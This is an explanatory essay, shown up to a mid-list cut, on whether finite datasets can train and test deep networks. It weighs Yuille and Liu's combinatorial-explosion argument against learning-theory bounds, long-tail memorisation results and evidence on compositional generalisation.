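# Whether finite datasets can be large enough to train and test deep networks for the real world

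## The argument that no dataset is large enough

A deep neural network, or deep network, is a computer program that engineers build mainly from examples and only in small part from rules. To make one that finds pedestrians, they mark the pedestrians in a set of photographs, then run a fitting procedure that adjusts the program until its output matches the marks. Deep networks now analyze medical scans, transcribe speech and steer cars. Much of their success comes from the size of the datasets, or collections of examples, that engineers use to fit and test them.

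Every dataset is finite, but the range of situations a network may face in use is enormous. A street scene can vary in weather, light, the position of every car and the clothes of every pedestrian, and each additional factor multiplies the number of possible scenes. In *Deep Nets*, an opinion paper, Yuille and Liu (2018), two computer vision researchers at Johns Hopkins University, concluded that datasets may never be large enough to train or test deep networks for the most complex visual tasks. The worry is most serious in uses such as driving, where a single rare mistake can kill. Yuille and Liu restated the argument in 2019 in a shorter and plainer essay for the online magazine The Gradient, *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, and a journal version of the original paper came out in 2021.

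### Training, testing and two kinds of error

The fitting procedure is easiest to follow in the Perceptron, an early ancestor of today's networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. According to Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, the machine read an image of 20 by 20 pixels through 400 light sensors, multiplied the brightness of each pixel by a coefficient, and added up the products. It put the image in one class if the total was positive and in the other if not. After each mistake, it corrected its coefficients slightly. Rosenblatt observed that if any set of coefficients could sort all the images correctly, the machine would find one after a limited number of mistakes, and a proof soon followed.

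A deep network stacks many such units in layers. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from the layer below, applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and passes the result upward, and the top layer delivers the answer. The coefficients, now called weights, can number in the billions. To fit them, engineers first choose a loss function L, which is zero for a correct answer and larger for a worse one. Given a training set of n inputs x₁ … xₙ with correct answers y₁ … yₙ, and writing f(x) for the network's answer to input x, they look for the weights that minimise the average loss:

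(1/n) × [ L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. The computer takes a few examples at a time, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers it.

A low loss on the training set is little evidence that a network will work on new data, since a program that had only memorised the examples would achieve it too. In *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network trained on 40 photographs of cats and 40 of trucks classified all 80 correctly, but got only 78.8% right among photographs held back from training, where guessing would get about half. Researchers therefore split their data into a training set and a test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the one simple trick that machine learning depends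 on: developers may do whatever they like with the training set, but performance on the test set determines how their models rank.

The meaning of a test score depends on the assumption that the training and test sets are random samples from one probability distribution. Imagine an urn that holds every photograph a certain source could supply, with many copies of common scenes and few of odd ones. The distribution is in effect a list of everything in the urn with its frequency. If both sets are drawn at random from the urn, the test photographs are new to the network but of the same kinds and in the same proportions as the training photographs, so the share it gets wrong is a fair estimate of the share it would get wrong across the whole urn. Inputs from this urn are called *in distribution*, and inputs from another source, or from the same source after the proportions have shifted, are called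 *out of distribution*. The test score guarantees nothing about the network's performance on out-of-distribution inputs.

Most published scores come from testing an algorithm on data from the same source as its training data. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, note that researchers compare vision algorithms by their average loss on such data, and that the algorithms generally struggle on data from a very different source. One of their examples is an object detector trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that makes mistakes when engineers put it in an automated car.

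Even when all the images come from one urn, a network with a low average error can fail completely on rare inputs. Suppose that one in every 10,000 images from a car's camera shows a baby sitting in the road, and that a network misses the baby every time but handles every other image correctly. Its *average-case error*, the share of inputs it gets wrong, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.01%. Its *worst-case error*, the largest error it makes on any input in a stated set, is 100%, because it always misses the baby. A random test set of 1,000 images would contain no such image about nine times in ten, and the network would then handle every test image correctly.

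### The combinatorial explosion

Yuille and Liu start from the number of possible images. A *factor* is anything that can vary in an image, and a *combination* is one choice of value for every factor. The number of combinations is the product of the number of values each factor can take, so it grows exponentially as factors are added. This growth is the *combinatorial explosion*.

In Yuille and Liu's deliberately simple example, a computer graphics program renders a single object against a limited choice of backgrounds, using 13 parameters such as camera position, lighting and the object's texture. If each parameter can take 1,000 values, the program can produce 1,000¹³ = 10³⁹ different images. Yuille and Liu estimate that a person sees about 10⁹ images a year, counting 30 a second, a figure that assumes the eyes are open day and night. At that rate, seeing every image of this one object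 would take 10³⁰ years.

The preprint describes 10³⁹ images as "10³⁰ orders of magnitude larger" than any existing dataset. This must be a slip, because an order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the phrase literally means a factor of one followed by 10³⁰ zeros. If the largest datasets hold around a billion images, the actual factor is about 10³⁰, or 30 orders of magnitude. *Coverage* is the share of a stated set of combinations that a dataset contains. A billion images cover one part in 10³⁰ of what the little program can draw. Collecting a million times more data would raise the share to one part in 10²⁴, but adding two parameters with 1,000 values each would cancel the gain.

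The example assumes 1,000 values per parameter, and with only ten the count falls to 10¹³. But the example leaves out most of what varies in a real scene, including how objects are arranged and which parts of them are hidden behind others. If the outline of one object is divided into 100 patches, each either visible or hidden, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of concealment, or roughly 10³⁰, even if nothing else in the picture changes.

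Yuille and Liu draw two questions from this. The first is how to train an algorithm on a finite dataset so that it performs well on the vastly larger set of images that the real world can produce. The second is how to test whether it does, since every test also uses a finite subset of those images. Answering the first question would leave the second open, because a network might handle every image correctly without anyone being able to know it.

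They also point to a gap in theory. The usual method assumes that training and test data are random draws from some unknown distribution, which they say helps only if there are enough draws to represent that distribution. To their knowledge, researchers on the foundations of machine learning had never directly addressed this requirement. The field's theorems instead concern how much data a learner needs relative to the number of hypotheses it might consider.

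### The argument in numbered premises

Yuille and Liu wrote an essay and not a proof, but their reasoning comes apart into five claims.

1. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of factors.
2. Any dataset that people could obtain holds a vanishing share of those inputs.
3. A deep network is reliable only on inputs like those in its training set.
4. A test on sampled inputs gives little information about the rest.
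5. In safety-critical tasks, failure on rare inputs is unacceptable.

Premises 1 to 3 lead to the *training conclusion* that a deep network trained on any obtainable dataset will be unreliable over much of the *input space*, the set of all inputs it could be given. Premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 lead to the *testing conclusion* that no obtainable test set can establish that a network is fit for a safety-critical task.

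Premise 1 is arithmetic, provided that the factors can vary independently. Premise 2 follows from Premise 1 and the cost of collecting images, and hardly anyone disputes it. But both premises give every combination equal weight, although some combinations occur constantly in the world and others almost never. A network could fail on most of the 10³⁹ renderings and still have a tiny average-case error if the ones it fails on hardly ever occur.

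The training conclusion therefore depends mainly on premise 3. Yuille and Liu support it partly with their view that a deep network stores something like a dictionary of templates, which are patterns of image intensity at several scales. On this view, the network can use the templates to represent an enormous variety of images and can interpolate between them, but it cannot go far beyond the patterns in its training set. They also cite failures. In Caltech101, an early dataset, only the fish had water behind them, so an algorithm could score well at recognising fish by detecting water. Early captioning datasets showed giraffes only near trees, and programs trained on them left the giraffe out of the caption when a picture had no trees, even if the giraffe was the most prominent thing in it. Their other examples include a detector that missed sofas from unusual viewpoints and a network that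 mistook a monkey for a human after someone pasted a guitar into the picture.

Such cases show that networks sometimes fail on new combinations of familiar things, but not how often they fail or whether a better dataset would fix the problem. The essay also leaves a step between premises 2 and 3 implicit. Whether a dataset containing one image in 10³⁰ is too small depends on how many images are similar to those in the dataset, in whatever sense of "similar" governs the network's behaviour. If it means nearly the same pixel for pixel, the network is reliable on only a tiny fraction of images, and the training conclusion follows. If it means made of the same kinds of parts under the same kinds of lighting, a few million photographs might resemble almost everything a camera will ever record.

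Yuille and Liu also compare deep networks with people, who see about a billion images a year. They remark that this number is large but not combinatorial, yet human vision copes with new scenes. Finite experience can evidently be enough for some learners, so their case against deep networks has to rest on what the networks extract from data, not just on how little data there is.

Premise 4 also needs qualifying. A random test set can estimate average-case error well even when it covers a tiny share of the input space. Opinion pollsters similarly learn a good deal about a nation of millions by questioning a thousand people, because the accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. Yuille and Liu write in their Gradient essay that average-case results may not be meaningful if the dataset fails to capture the combinatorial complexity of the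 problem. That is right if the test images come from a narrower source than the real world, as benchmark images usually do, or if the average is the wrong thing to measure, but it is not true of random samples in general. Premise 4 does hold for particular inputs and for a *rare event*, a kind of input so infrequent that a dataset has few or no examples of it, so the testing conclusion also needs premise 5.

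The paper illustrates premise 5 with two recurring examples, a car that runs over a baby and a diagnostic program that overlooks a tumour. Datasets for training driverless cars, according to the paper, almost never contain babies sitting in the road. Getting such an image right therefore does little to reduce the average loss during training, and getting it wrong barely lowers the average test score. For this reason, the paper suggests that testers of safety-critical systems look for the worst cases instead of averaging.

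### What Yuille and Liu did not claim

The paper as a whole is more guarded than its most pessimistic sentence. It says that deep networks "in their current forms" are highly unlikely to cope with the explosion, and that datasets "may never be large enough". It describes the failures it lists as early warning signs, none of them necessarily a deal-breaker, and predicts that networks will overcome them in certain visual domains.

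Medical imaging is an exception to premise 1. Medical images vary comparatively little in context (the pancreas, for example, always lies close to the duodenum), and Yuille and Liu expect deep networks to be extremely successful there. Premise 5 still applies, and a missed cancer is one of their examples of a disastrous error.

They also don't propose abandoning deep networks, which they say will surely be part of the solution. They want to add other methods, above all compositional models, which explicitly represent a scene as parts put together by rules.

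### The opposing view: scale and diversity are enough

Many people who build large networks accept that no dataset can contain every combination, but deny that it needs to. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, stated this view in general terms in a February 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei has held since 2017 that clever new methods matter little compared with a few factors, including computing power and the quantity and breadth of data.

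Breadth is the part that bears on Yuille and Liu's argument. Amodei recalled that GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, learned from a narrow body of literary text, and that progress on such text carried over poorly to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a wide collection of web pages and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it would continue the pattern with a rough linear regression, though it had never encountered that exact problem. Amodei said that training aims for enough variety that the model can handle new arrangements of words, not for exposure to every possible arrangement. This position accepts premises 1 and 2 of the numbered argument and rejects premise 3.

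Patel asked why, if models generalise so well, companies pay for training environments that teach them to use particular office programs. Amodei answered that these environments, too, are meant to broaden the data rather than cover skills one by one, but he conceded that it is a puzzle why models need trillions of words when people manage with far fewer. Part of the explanation may be that people inherit much from evolution, while a network starts from random weights. This testimony comes from the head of a company that sells such models. It also concerns language and what models can typically do, so it bears much more on the conclusion about training than on rare failures.

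Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) provide controlled evidence for the same position in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built artificial families of tasks by combining a few modules from a larger set, so that the number of possible tasks grew exponentially with the number of modules in each combination. They then trained ordinary networks on some of the combinations and tested them on the rest, which in some runs made up at least 99% of the total. Performance on the unseen combinations improved with more training tasks and larger networks, and the number of training tasks needed for good results grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. This success required every module to appear in training and no group of modules to appear only in isolation from the rest.

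Redhardt and colleagues agree that physical limits make it impossible to collect data covering every combination. But they find that a network may not need them all, at least where the underlying parts are few and cleanly defined, as they were in these synthetic tasks and often are not in a photograph. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied the quantity of data and the diversity of combinations separately in image experiments. It reports that more data of the same kind was not enough and that generalisation required more diverse combinations.

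Alan Yuille has since moved some way towards this view. In 2026 Yuille and Kersten still blamed undersized datasets for the failures of earlier networks, both on data from new sources and on images with tiny, deliberately misleading changes. But they called foundation models, large networks trained on huge, varied datasets and then adapted to many tasks, "very exciting". They see these models as a sign that, for some visual tasks, there is a critical size of dataset beyond which an algorithm works on almost all real-world images. For those tasks, this is a substantial retreat from the conclusion about training. The conclusion about testing is unaffected, because a system that works on almost all images may still miss the baby in the road. Yuille and Kersten also conjecture that AI with understandable failure modes and performance guarantees will need explicit models of the world as well as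 data.

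## The size of the input space and the amount of data needed

The step from premises 1 and 2 to the training conclusion rests on comparing the number of images in a dataset with the number that could occur. Handwritten digits show that this comparison is a poor guide to whether a dataset is large enough for training. MNIST, a standard collection of scanned digits, stores each digit as 784 pixels (28 by 28), each with one of 256 levels of grey. That allows 256⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, vastly more than the 10³⁹ renderings in Yuille and Liu's example. The training set contains only 60,000 images, yet networks trained on it classify over 99% of new digits correctly. Feldman (2019) quotes 99.2% for one of them in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*

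Part of the explanation is that almost all of the 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images look like television static, and nobody will ever write one. Tsotsos and Luo (2021), in *Probing the Effect of Selection Bias on Generalization*, point out that most arrays of pixels likewise do not show a scene that a camera could have captured. Even with the static left out, ImageNet covers only a tiny share of the remaining images. Tsotsos and Luo cite an estimate that people could tell apart at least 5³⁶ images, or about 10²⁵, which is 10¹⁸ times the size of ImageNet. If a network learns from so small a share, the reason must lie in the task and in how the network learns.

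### A bound that ignores the number of inputs

Learning theorists have a standard way to calculate how many examples are enough. In the simplest version, someone draws up a finite list of candidate rules before seeing any data, and one rule on the list is always right. The learner receives random examples with correct answers and picks any rule that fits them all. With m examples, the chosen rule will *probably* be *approximately correct*, or PAC, provided that

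m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here H is the list of rules (theorists call them hypotheses), |H| is the number of rules on it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The highest error rate the user will accept is ε, and δ is the probability of drawing a sample for which the chosen rule's error rate exceeds ε.

In the proof, a rule is bad if it gets more than a share ε of inputs wrong, weighted by how often they occur. A bad rule answers one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it answers all m correctly with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The list has at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the data is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound, which does not depend on the number of possible inputs.

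Suppose that a million bits are enough to write down any rule on the list. Then there are 2^1,000,000 rules, and ln|H| is about 693,000. For an error rate of 1% and a 5% risk of an unlucky sample, the learner needs about 69 million examples. Cutting the risk from 5% to one in a million adds only about a thousand examples. The number of examples needed is the same whether there are 10³⁹ possible inputs or 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

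In PAC theorems, the amount of training data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Yuille and Liu overstate the requirement when they describe the theorems' key insight as needing much more training data than there are hypotheses. For million-bit rules, that would mean more than 2^1,000,000 examples, a number with about 300,000 digits, instead of 69 million.

However, the guarantee has two large gaps. It covers only average-case error, so a rule with a 1% error rate could still miss every baby in the road. Lowering the allowed error rate ε to one in a billion would take nearly 700 trillion examples with the same list of rules. The guarantee also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Tsotsos and Luo imagine a large collection of natural photographs in which the light always comes from the same position. More photographs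 of that kind would satisfy the bound but wouldn't prepare a network for light from other positions.

### Why the bound rarely helps with deep networks

A deep network can express an enormous number of rules. Even a small digit classifier with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each takes 3.2 million bits to write down. With 60,000 training examples, the PAC bound guarantees only that its error rate will be below about 3,700%. Theorists call such a guarantee *vacuous* because no error rate can exceed 100%.

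More refined versions replace the number of rules with other measures of a network's flexibility, such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which also works for infinite sets of rules. According to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), these usually give vacuous results for large networks too, largely because of the number of parameters. Another reason, according to Tsotsos and Luo, is that VC bounds must hold for every possible distribution and every training method that minimises mistakes on the training data.

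Feldman recounts an experiment in which researchers trained ordinary networks on ImageNet images with completely random labels. The networks still fitted over 90% of the training labels but were wrong on 99.9% of new images. The same kind of network can therefore learn something useful or memorise random labels. A bound that depends only on what a network could learn has to allow for such memorisation, so a useful bound must take account of what the network actually learned.

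Some researchers measure how far they can compress the trained network. They then replace ln|H| with roughly the length of the shortest file that reproduces the network's behaviour. A network with billions of weights counts as a simple rule if a small file can reproduce its behaviour.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. An earlier bound had treated whole documents as the examples, but models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, and the compression this bound required ruined their performance. Finzi and colleagues treated tokens as the examples instead. With typical values, their bound on the gap between the training loss and the expected loss is about 1.8 nats (units of information) per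 token. The training loss itself is around 2 nats, which is like choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Adding the gap gives a guarantee equivalent to choosing among about 45, compared with 50,000 for blind guessing. The bound also tightened as the models grew. But it covers only the choice of the next token after passages that occur in the training data, not after new passages, where new combinations would appear.

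Other guarantees are only slightly better than random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the features active inside a model instead of its weights. Its bound for the smallest version of GPT-2 is 14.8 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.4.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtained the tightest of these results in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights, and trained it on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with 439,000 to 2.5 million problems in each domain. They first trained a "teacher" version without limiting its size, then trained a "student" to imitate it while changing only a tiny set of numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. Since the base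 model was fixed in advance, only the student's changes counted towards the length of the file. The accuracy guaranteed with 95% confidence was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

This is good evidence that a finite dataset can support a meaningful guarantee over an enormous space of possible texts. But the guarantee covers only average accuracy, and a penalty of several points is far too large for a task where one error in a million matters. Zhu and colleagues also note that their bounds fail if the model is used on problems that differ from those in training, unless someone has labelled data from the new source. Nobody has shown that models much larger than these can be compressed as severely without losing accuracy.

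### What happens without assumptions

The PAC bound assumes that the list of rules is limited and contains a correct one. Without that assumption, the amount of data needed can again grow exponentially with the number of factors. A task with n yes-or-no factors has 2ⁿ possible inputs. Suppose the correct answer to each input is also yes or no, and every way of assigning answers to inputs is equally likely. For any input missing from the training data, half of the assignments that fit the data give "yes" and half give "no". Every learner will therefore be right half the time, on average, on unseen inputs.

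This is a simple form of the no-free-lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in 1996. To reach a 1% error rate over all inputs, a learner would have to see 98% of them and guess the rest. That means about a billion different examples for 30 factors, a trillion for 40, and more than 10³⁰ for 100.

The theorem is consistent with the PAC bound. A list of every possible assignment has 2^(2ⁿ) entries, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to 2ⁿ. The size of the input space determines the amount of data needed only when a learner has to consider every possible rule.

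In practice it need not. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of data. Almost all strings are nearly impossible to compress, so nearly all the assignments the theorem averages over are patternless noise. Real tasks share a lot of structure, and the paper argues that neural networks are biased towards rules with such structure. This reply is persuasive for tasks that networks already do well, but it is an empirical claim that needs checking for each new task.

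### Assumptions that tame the exponent

The assumption that similar inputs have similar answers may be too weak by itself, because a learner would then need an example close to every input it might receive. If one quantity varies, ten evenly spaced examples might be enough, but two quantities need a grid of 100 and d quantities need 10ᵈ. Mathematicians call this growth the *curse of dimensionality*. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, the grid would have 10⁷⁸⁴ points.

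Language modellers encountered the curse of dimensionality decades ago. In the 1980s and 1990s, the dominant programs predicted each word from the two before it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such programs can use more words, but the data they need grows exponentially with the number of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences. Today's models use thousands of words at a time, so they cannot be learning simply by recording how often each sequence occurs.

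Stronger assumptions shrink the exponent or move it to a harmless place in the formula. One such assumption is *smoothness*. If the correct answer can be differentiated s times with respect to the input without producing a jump, the number of examples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as (1/ε)^(d/s) instead of (1/ε)ᵈ. Removing the curse of dimensionality then requires s to grow along with d. This is a strong assumption for images, where one short stroke turns a 1 into a 7.

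Less data is also needed if the inputs that occur lie near a *low-dimensional surface*. People who write a 7 can vary its slant, width, thickness and a few other features, but they cannot set 784 pixels independently. If a dozen such features describe the digits, d falls from 784 to 12. A grid with ten steps in each direction would still have a trillion points, so the lower dimension alone cannot explain why 60,000 examples are enough. The correct answer must also stay the same over large regions of the surface, just as a 7 remains a 7 at almost any slant.

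Another assumption is that only a few factors matter at a time. The *interaction order* is the largest number of factors that a system must consider jointly to get the right answer. In the example with 13 parameters and 1,000 values for each, if the answer is a sum of contributions that each depend on just two parameters, there are 78 pairs of parameters and a million settings for each pair. That leaves at most 78 million unknown numbers to learn, instead of one for each of 10³⁹ images. If the contributions depend on three parameters, the count rises to 286 billion. The count grows exponentially with the interaction order, but much more slowly with the number of parameters. Compositional structure, in which a few rules combine familiar parts, is a richer assumption of the same sort.

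These assumptions explain how a network could learn from a tiny fraction of its input space, so premises 1 and 2 alone do not establish the training conclusion. But no finite dataset can fully confirm the assumptions. For example, a rule of interaction order two might fit a car's data perfectly even though the correct response changes when three particular conditions coincide. If those conditions never coincided in the data, neither the training loss nor a test drawn from the same data would reveal the problem.

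### Weighting inputs by how often they occur

Coverage ignores how often each combination occurs. A more useful question is how often a system in use will meet something unfamiliar. Suppose engineers sort 100,000 events from a car's log into kinds, such as "cyclist overtakes on the right", and find 500 kinds that occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event is of a kind absent from the log is

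(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of events) = 500 / 100,000 = 0.5%

so about one event in 200 should be of a new kind.

The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and gave most of the credit to Alan Turing. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a straightforward justification for it, but Good later forgot the details. Hsu (2025) gives a short justification in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*. An event would have surprised someone who had seen only the other events in the log if none of them were of the same kind. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of events for which this is true, which are those whose kind appears exactly once in the full log.

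The formula can be used without knowing how many kinds exist. The chance of meeting a new kind depends on how frequency is spread among them. Feldman considers 50,000 kinds that follow Zipf's law, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In a random sample of 50,000 cases, about 17% belong to a kind that appears once. The chance that the next case is of a new kind is therefore also about 17%, even though the sample misses roughly three-quarters of the kinds. With a hundred times as many kinds, five million, the chance rises only to about 42%. If frequencies fall off faster, with the second kind a quarter as common as the first and the third a ninth, the chance is about 0.3% even with infinitely many kinds.

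Even in that last case, which seems favorable to finite data, the chance that the next example is of a new kind falls only with the square root of the sample size. Reducing it to one in a million would take nearly 500 billion examples.

The estimate depends on how people define a kind. If every distinct photograph is its own kind, the next one is certain to be new, and the estimate is uninformative. It also counts an unusual hat and a baby in the road equally, despite the difference in danger. Finally, it measures the chance of meeting a new kind, not the chance of an error, because a network may handle a new kind correctly by analogy with familiar ones.

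Models make errors on new cases when familiar cases give no information about them. Kalai and colleagues give the example of birthdays, which nobody can work out from other people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in a language model's training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after its initial training. Their proof applies to models that faithfully reproduce the statistics of their training text. Developers can avoid these errors by building a model that answers "I don't know", but it still can't give the correct birthday.

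### Memorising the long tail

A distribution has a *long tail* when many kinds of case are each rare but together make up a substantial share of all cases. Feldman argues that learners facing such a distribution must memorise some of their training examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. He counts an example as memorised if the learner gets it right after training on it, but would probably get it wrong if it had been left out of the training set.

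The argument starts from the observation that a category such as "bird" is a mixture of many subgroups, including different species photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A learner may need at least one example from a subgroup before it can classify the rest. Suppose only one of its n training images comes from a particular subgroup. Memorising that image will help with later images if the subgroup makes up about one in n of them, but not if the subgroup is so rare that no other member will turn up. The learner cannot determine from a single image how common the subgroup is, so it has to memorise both kinds of image or lose accuracy on the subgroups that do recur.

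In the Zipf example, 17% of new cases are of kinds missing from the finite sample. With ten equally common categories, even the best possible learner guesses only one in ten of these correctly, so it gets about 15% of all new cases wrong. A learner that does not fit the examples seen only once gets about another 7% wrong because it does not use the sample fully.

Experiments support this. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single example, largely prevents memorisation. Feldman cites experiments in which it reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Other researchers found that the mistakes of networks trained this way are mostly on outliers or untypical members of a category. When Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later removed memorised examples from training sets, accuracy fell significantly. They also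 found pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image made the network much worse at classifying the test image.

The formal argument applies only when a learner cannot work out a rare example's answer from the rest of the data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical results extend to typical datasets. When the argument applies, it gives premise 3 some support, because a network's success on a rare kind of example then depends on having seen at least one of that kind.

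Even so, a network may not need an example of every rare combination. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, proved that a simple linear model can memorise features it has seen only once and handle them correctly in combinations it has never seen. They also trained networks to add three handwritten digits, using training data in which 9 was the rarest digit, and tested them on sums containing a 9, most of them new combinations. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results did well, while one that took in all three images together did much worse.

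## Learning parts and rules instead of every combination

The digit-adding network that read each image separately had only ten shapes to learn, whereas a network that takes in three digits at once has 1,000 combinations to learn. With ten digits instead of three, there would be ten billion combinations but still only ten shapes. Finite data can determine the right behaviour on exponentially many inputs if the inputs consist of parts, the same rules combine those parts in every input, and the learner finds both the parts and the rules.

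### What counts as compositional structure

In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) define a function of d inputs as *compositionally sparse* if it can be built from smaller functions that each take at most c inputs, where c is a small constant that does not depend on d. Some of these smaller functions take the outputs of others as inputs. Their number may grow polynomially with d, for example as d² or d³, but not exponentially.

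*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) gives the example of multiplying eight numbers in pairs, then multiplying the four results in pairs, then the last two. Suppose that every number and every intermediate result can take 1,000 values. A table listing the answer for each possible input would need 1,000⁸ = 10²⁴ entries. A table for multiplying just two numbers would need a million, and the same table would work for all seven multiplications. The whole task has an interaction order of eight because the answer depends jointly on all eight numbers, but each step has an interaction order of only two. If a learner can find the steps, the smaller number determines how much data it needs.

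People also call deep networks compositional in a weaker sense, because each layer works on the output of the layer below. But in a standard fully connected layer, every unit can depend on every unit beneath it, so layering alone doesn't limit how many inputs interact. The networks that memorised random labels for ImageNet photographs were also compositional in this sense. Yuille and Liu call this weaker sense "a very different sense" from their own. The models they favour explicitly record which parts they have found and how those parts fit together, so they can use one representation to detect an object, its parts and its outline.

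Not every decomposition helps. In *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016), an earlier paper, Poggio and four colleagues point out that addition can be split into steps, but a deep network gains nothing from this. Multiplication and the logical AND are the standard cases where depth does help.

### Counting the unknowns

The simplest compositional structure is a sum. As a network processes an image, it turns the pixels into a list of numbers, or vector, that researchers call a *representation*. Trager, Perera and colleagues, in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, call a set of representations *linearly factored* if every value of every factor has its own vector and the representation of a combination is the sum of them:

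u(red, square, large) = u(red) + u(square) + u(large)

Changing red to blue then shifts the representation by the same amount, whatever the shape and size.

Suppose that k factors have n values each. Trager and colleagues show that at most 1 + k(n − 1) of the representations can be independent, and the rest can be computed from those by addition and subtraction. Yuille and Liu's rendering example has 13 parameters with 1,000 values each, which gives 1 + 13 × 999 = 12,988 vectors. One vector represents a baseline image, and the others are the 999 shifts away from that baseline for each parameter. Together, these vectors determine the representations of all 10³⁹ images.

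A plain sum fails if, for example, the effect of the lighting depends on the texture. Allowing for interactions between two parameters adds 999 × 999 corrections for each of the 78 pairs, and allowing for interactions among three adds another 999³ for each of the 286 triples.

| Parameters that can interact | Additional unknown vectors | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None (a plain sum) | 12,988 | 12,988 |
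| Two at a time | 77.8 million | 77.9 million |
| Three at a time | 285 billion | 285 billion |
| Four at a time | 712 trillion | 712 trillion |
| All thirteen | about 10³⁹ | 10³⁹ |

With corrections of every order, the total is exactly (1 + 999)¹³ = 10³⁹, one unknown for each possible image. The combinatorial explosion is therefore the extreme case in which all the parameters can interact at once. Whether a dataset can be large enough depends on the order of the interactions rather than the raw number of combinations. A billion images outnumber the unknowns if parameters interact in pairs, but fall short by a factor of nearly 300 if they interact in threes.

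These totals assume that every possible correction matters. If most are zero, a learner needs far fewer examples. Danhofer and colleagues cite a result for n yes-or-no factors where only s terms in the sum are non-zero. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to s²n, even though the learner doesn't know beforehand which terms are non-zero.

### Two combinations per value

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, the 2025 paper by Arnas Uselis, Andrea Dittadi and Seong Joon Oh, contains a theorem about how few combinations a learner must see. It covers two factors with n values each. If the representations are linearly factored, seeing each value in two combinations is enough to train a classifier that labels all the others perfectly. With four colours and four shapes, the training set looks like this:

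| | Square | Circle | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | seen | seen | | |
| Green | | seen | seen | |
| Blue | | | seen | seen |
| Yellow | seen | | | seen |

No one has shown the learner a red triangle, but it can work out the representation by taking the red circle, subtracting the green circle and adding the green triangle:

(red + circle) − (green + circle) + (green + triangle) = red + triangle

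Working out the red star takes two more steps, through the blue triangle and the blue star. With 1,000 colours and 1,000 shapes, 2,000 combinations would determine the other 998,000.

The learner needs the staggered pattern as well as two appearances of each value. Suppose it had seen red and green only as squares and circles, and blue and yellow only as triangles and stars. Each value would still appear twice, but no chain of additions and subtractions would lead from red to triangle. Redhardt and colleagues found the same condition in their experiments, where networks failed if some modules appeared only in isolation from the rest.

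The theorem assumes that the representation is already linearly factored, even for images of combinations that the classifier has never seen, so the saving applies only to the last stage of learning. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* reports that networks trained from scratch developed a strongly linear structure only when their training data covered most of the combinations. The theorem also requires the vectors for different values to be almost entirely independent of one another, which takes 2n − 1 dimensions for n colours and n shapes, or 1,999 for 1,000 of each. The paper concedes that this becomes impossible as the number of values grows.

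### When a sum is the only possibility

A sum of vectors might be just one of many arrangements that let a network handle new combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved that it is the only one if a system meets three requirements:

- *Divisibility*: for every combination, there are some representations to which the classifier would give exactly that combination of labels.
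- *Transferability*: after training on any permitted set of combinations, the classifier labels every combination correctly.
- *Stability*: classifiers trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to the same image.

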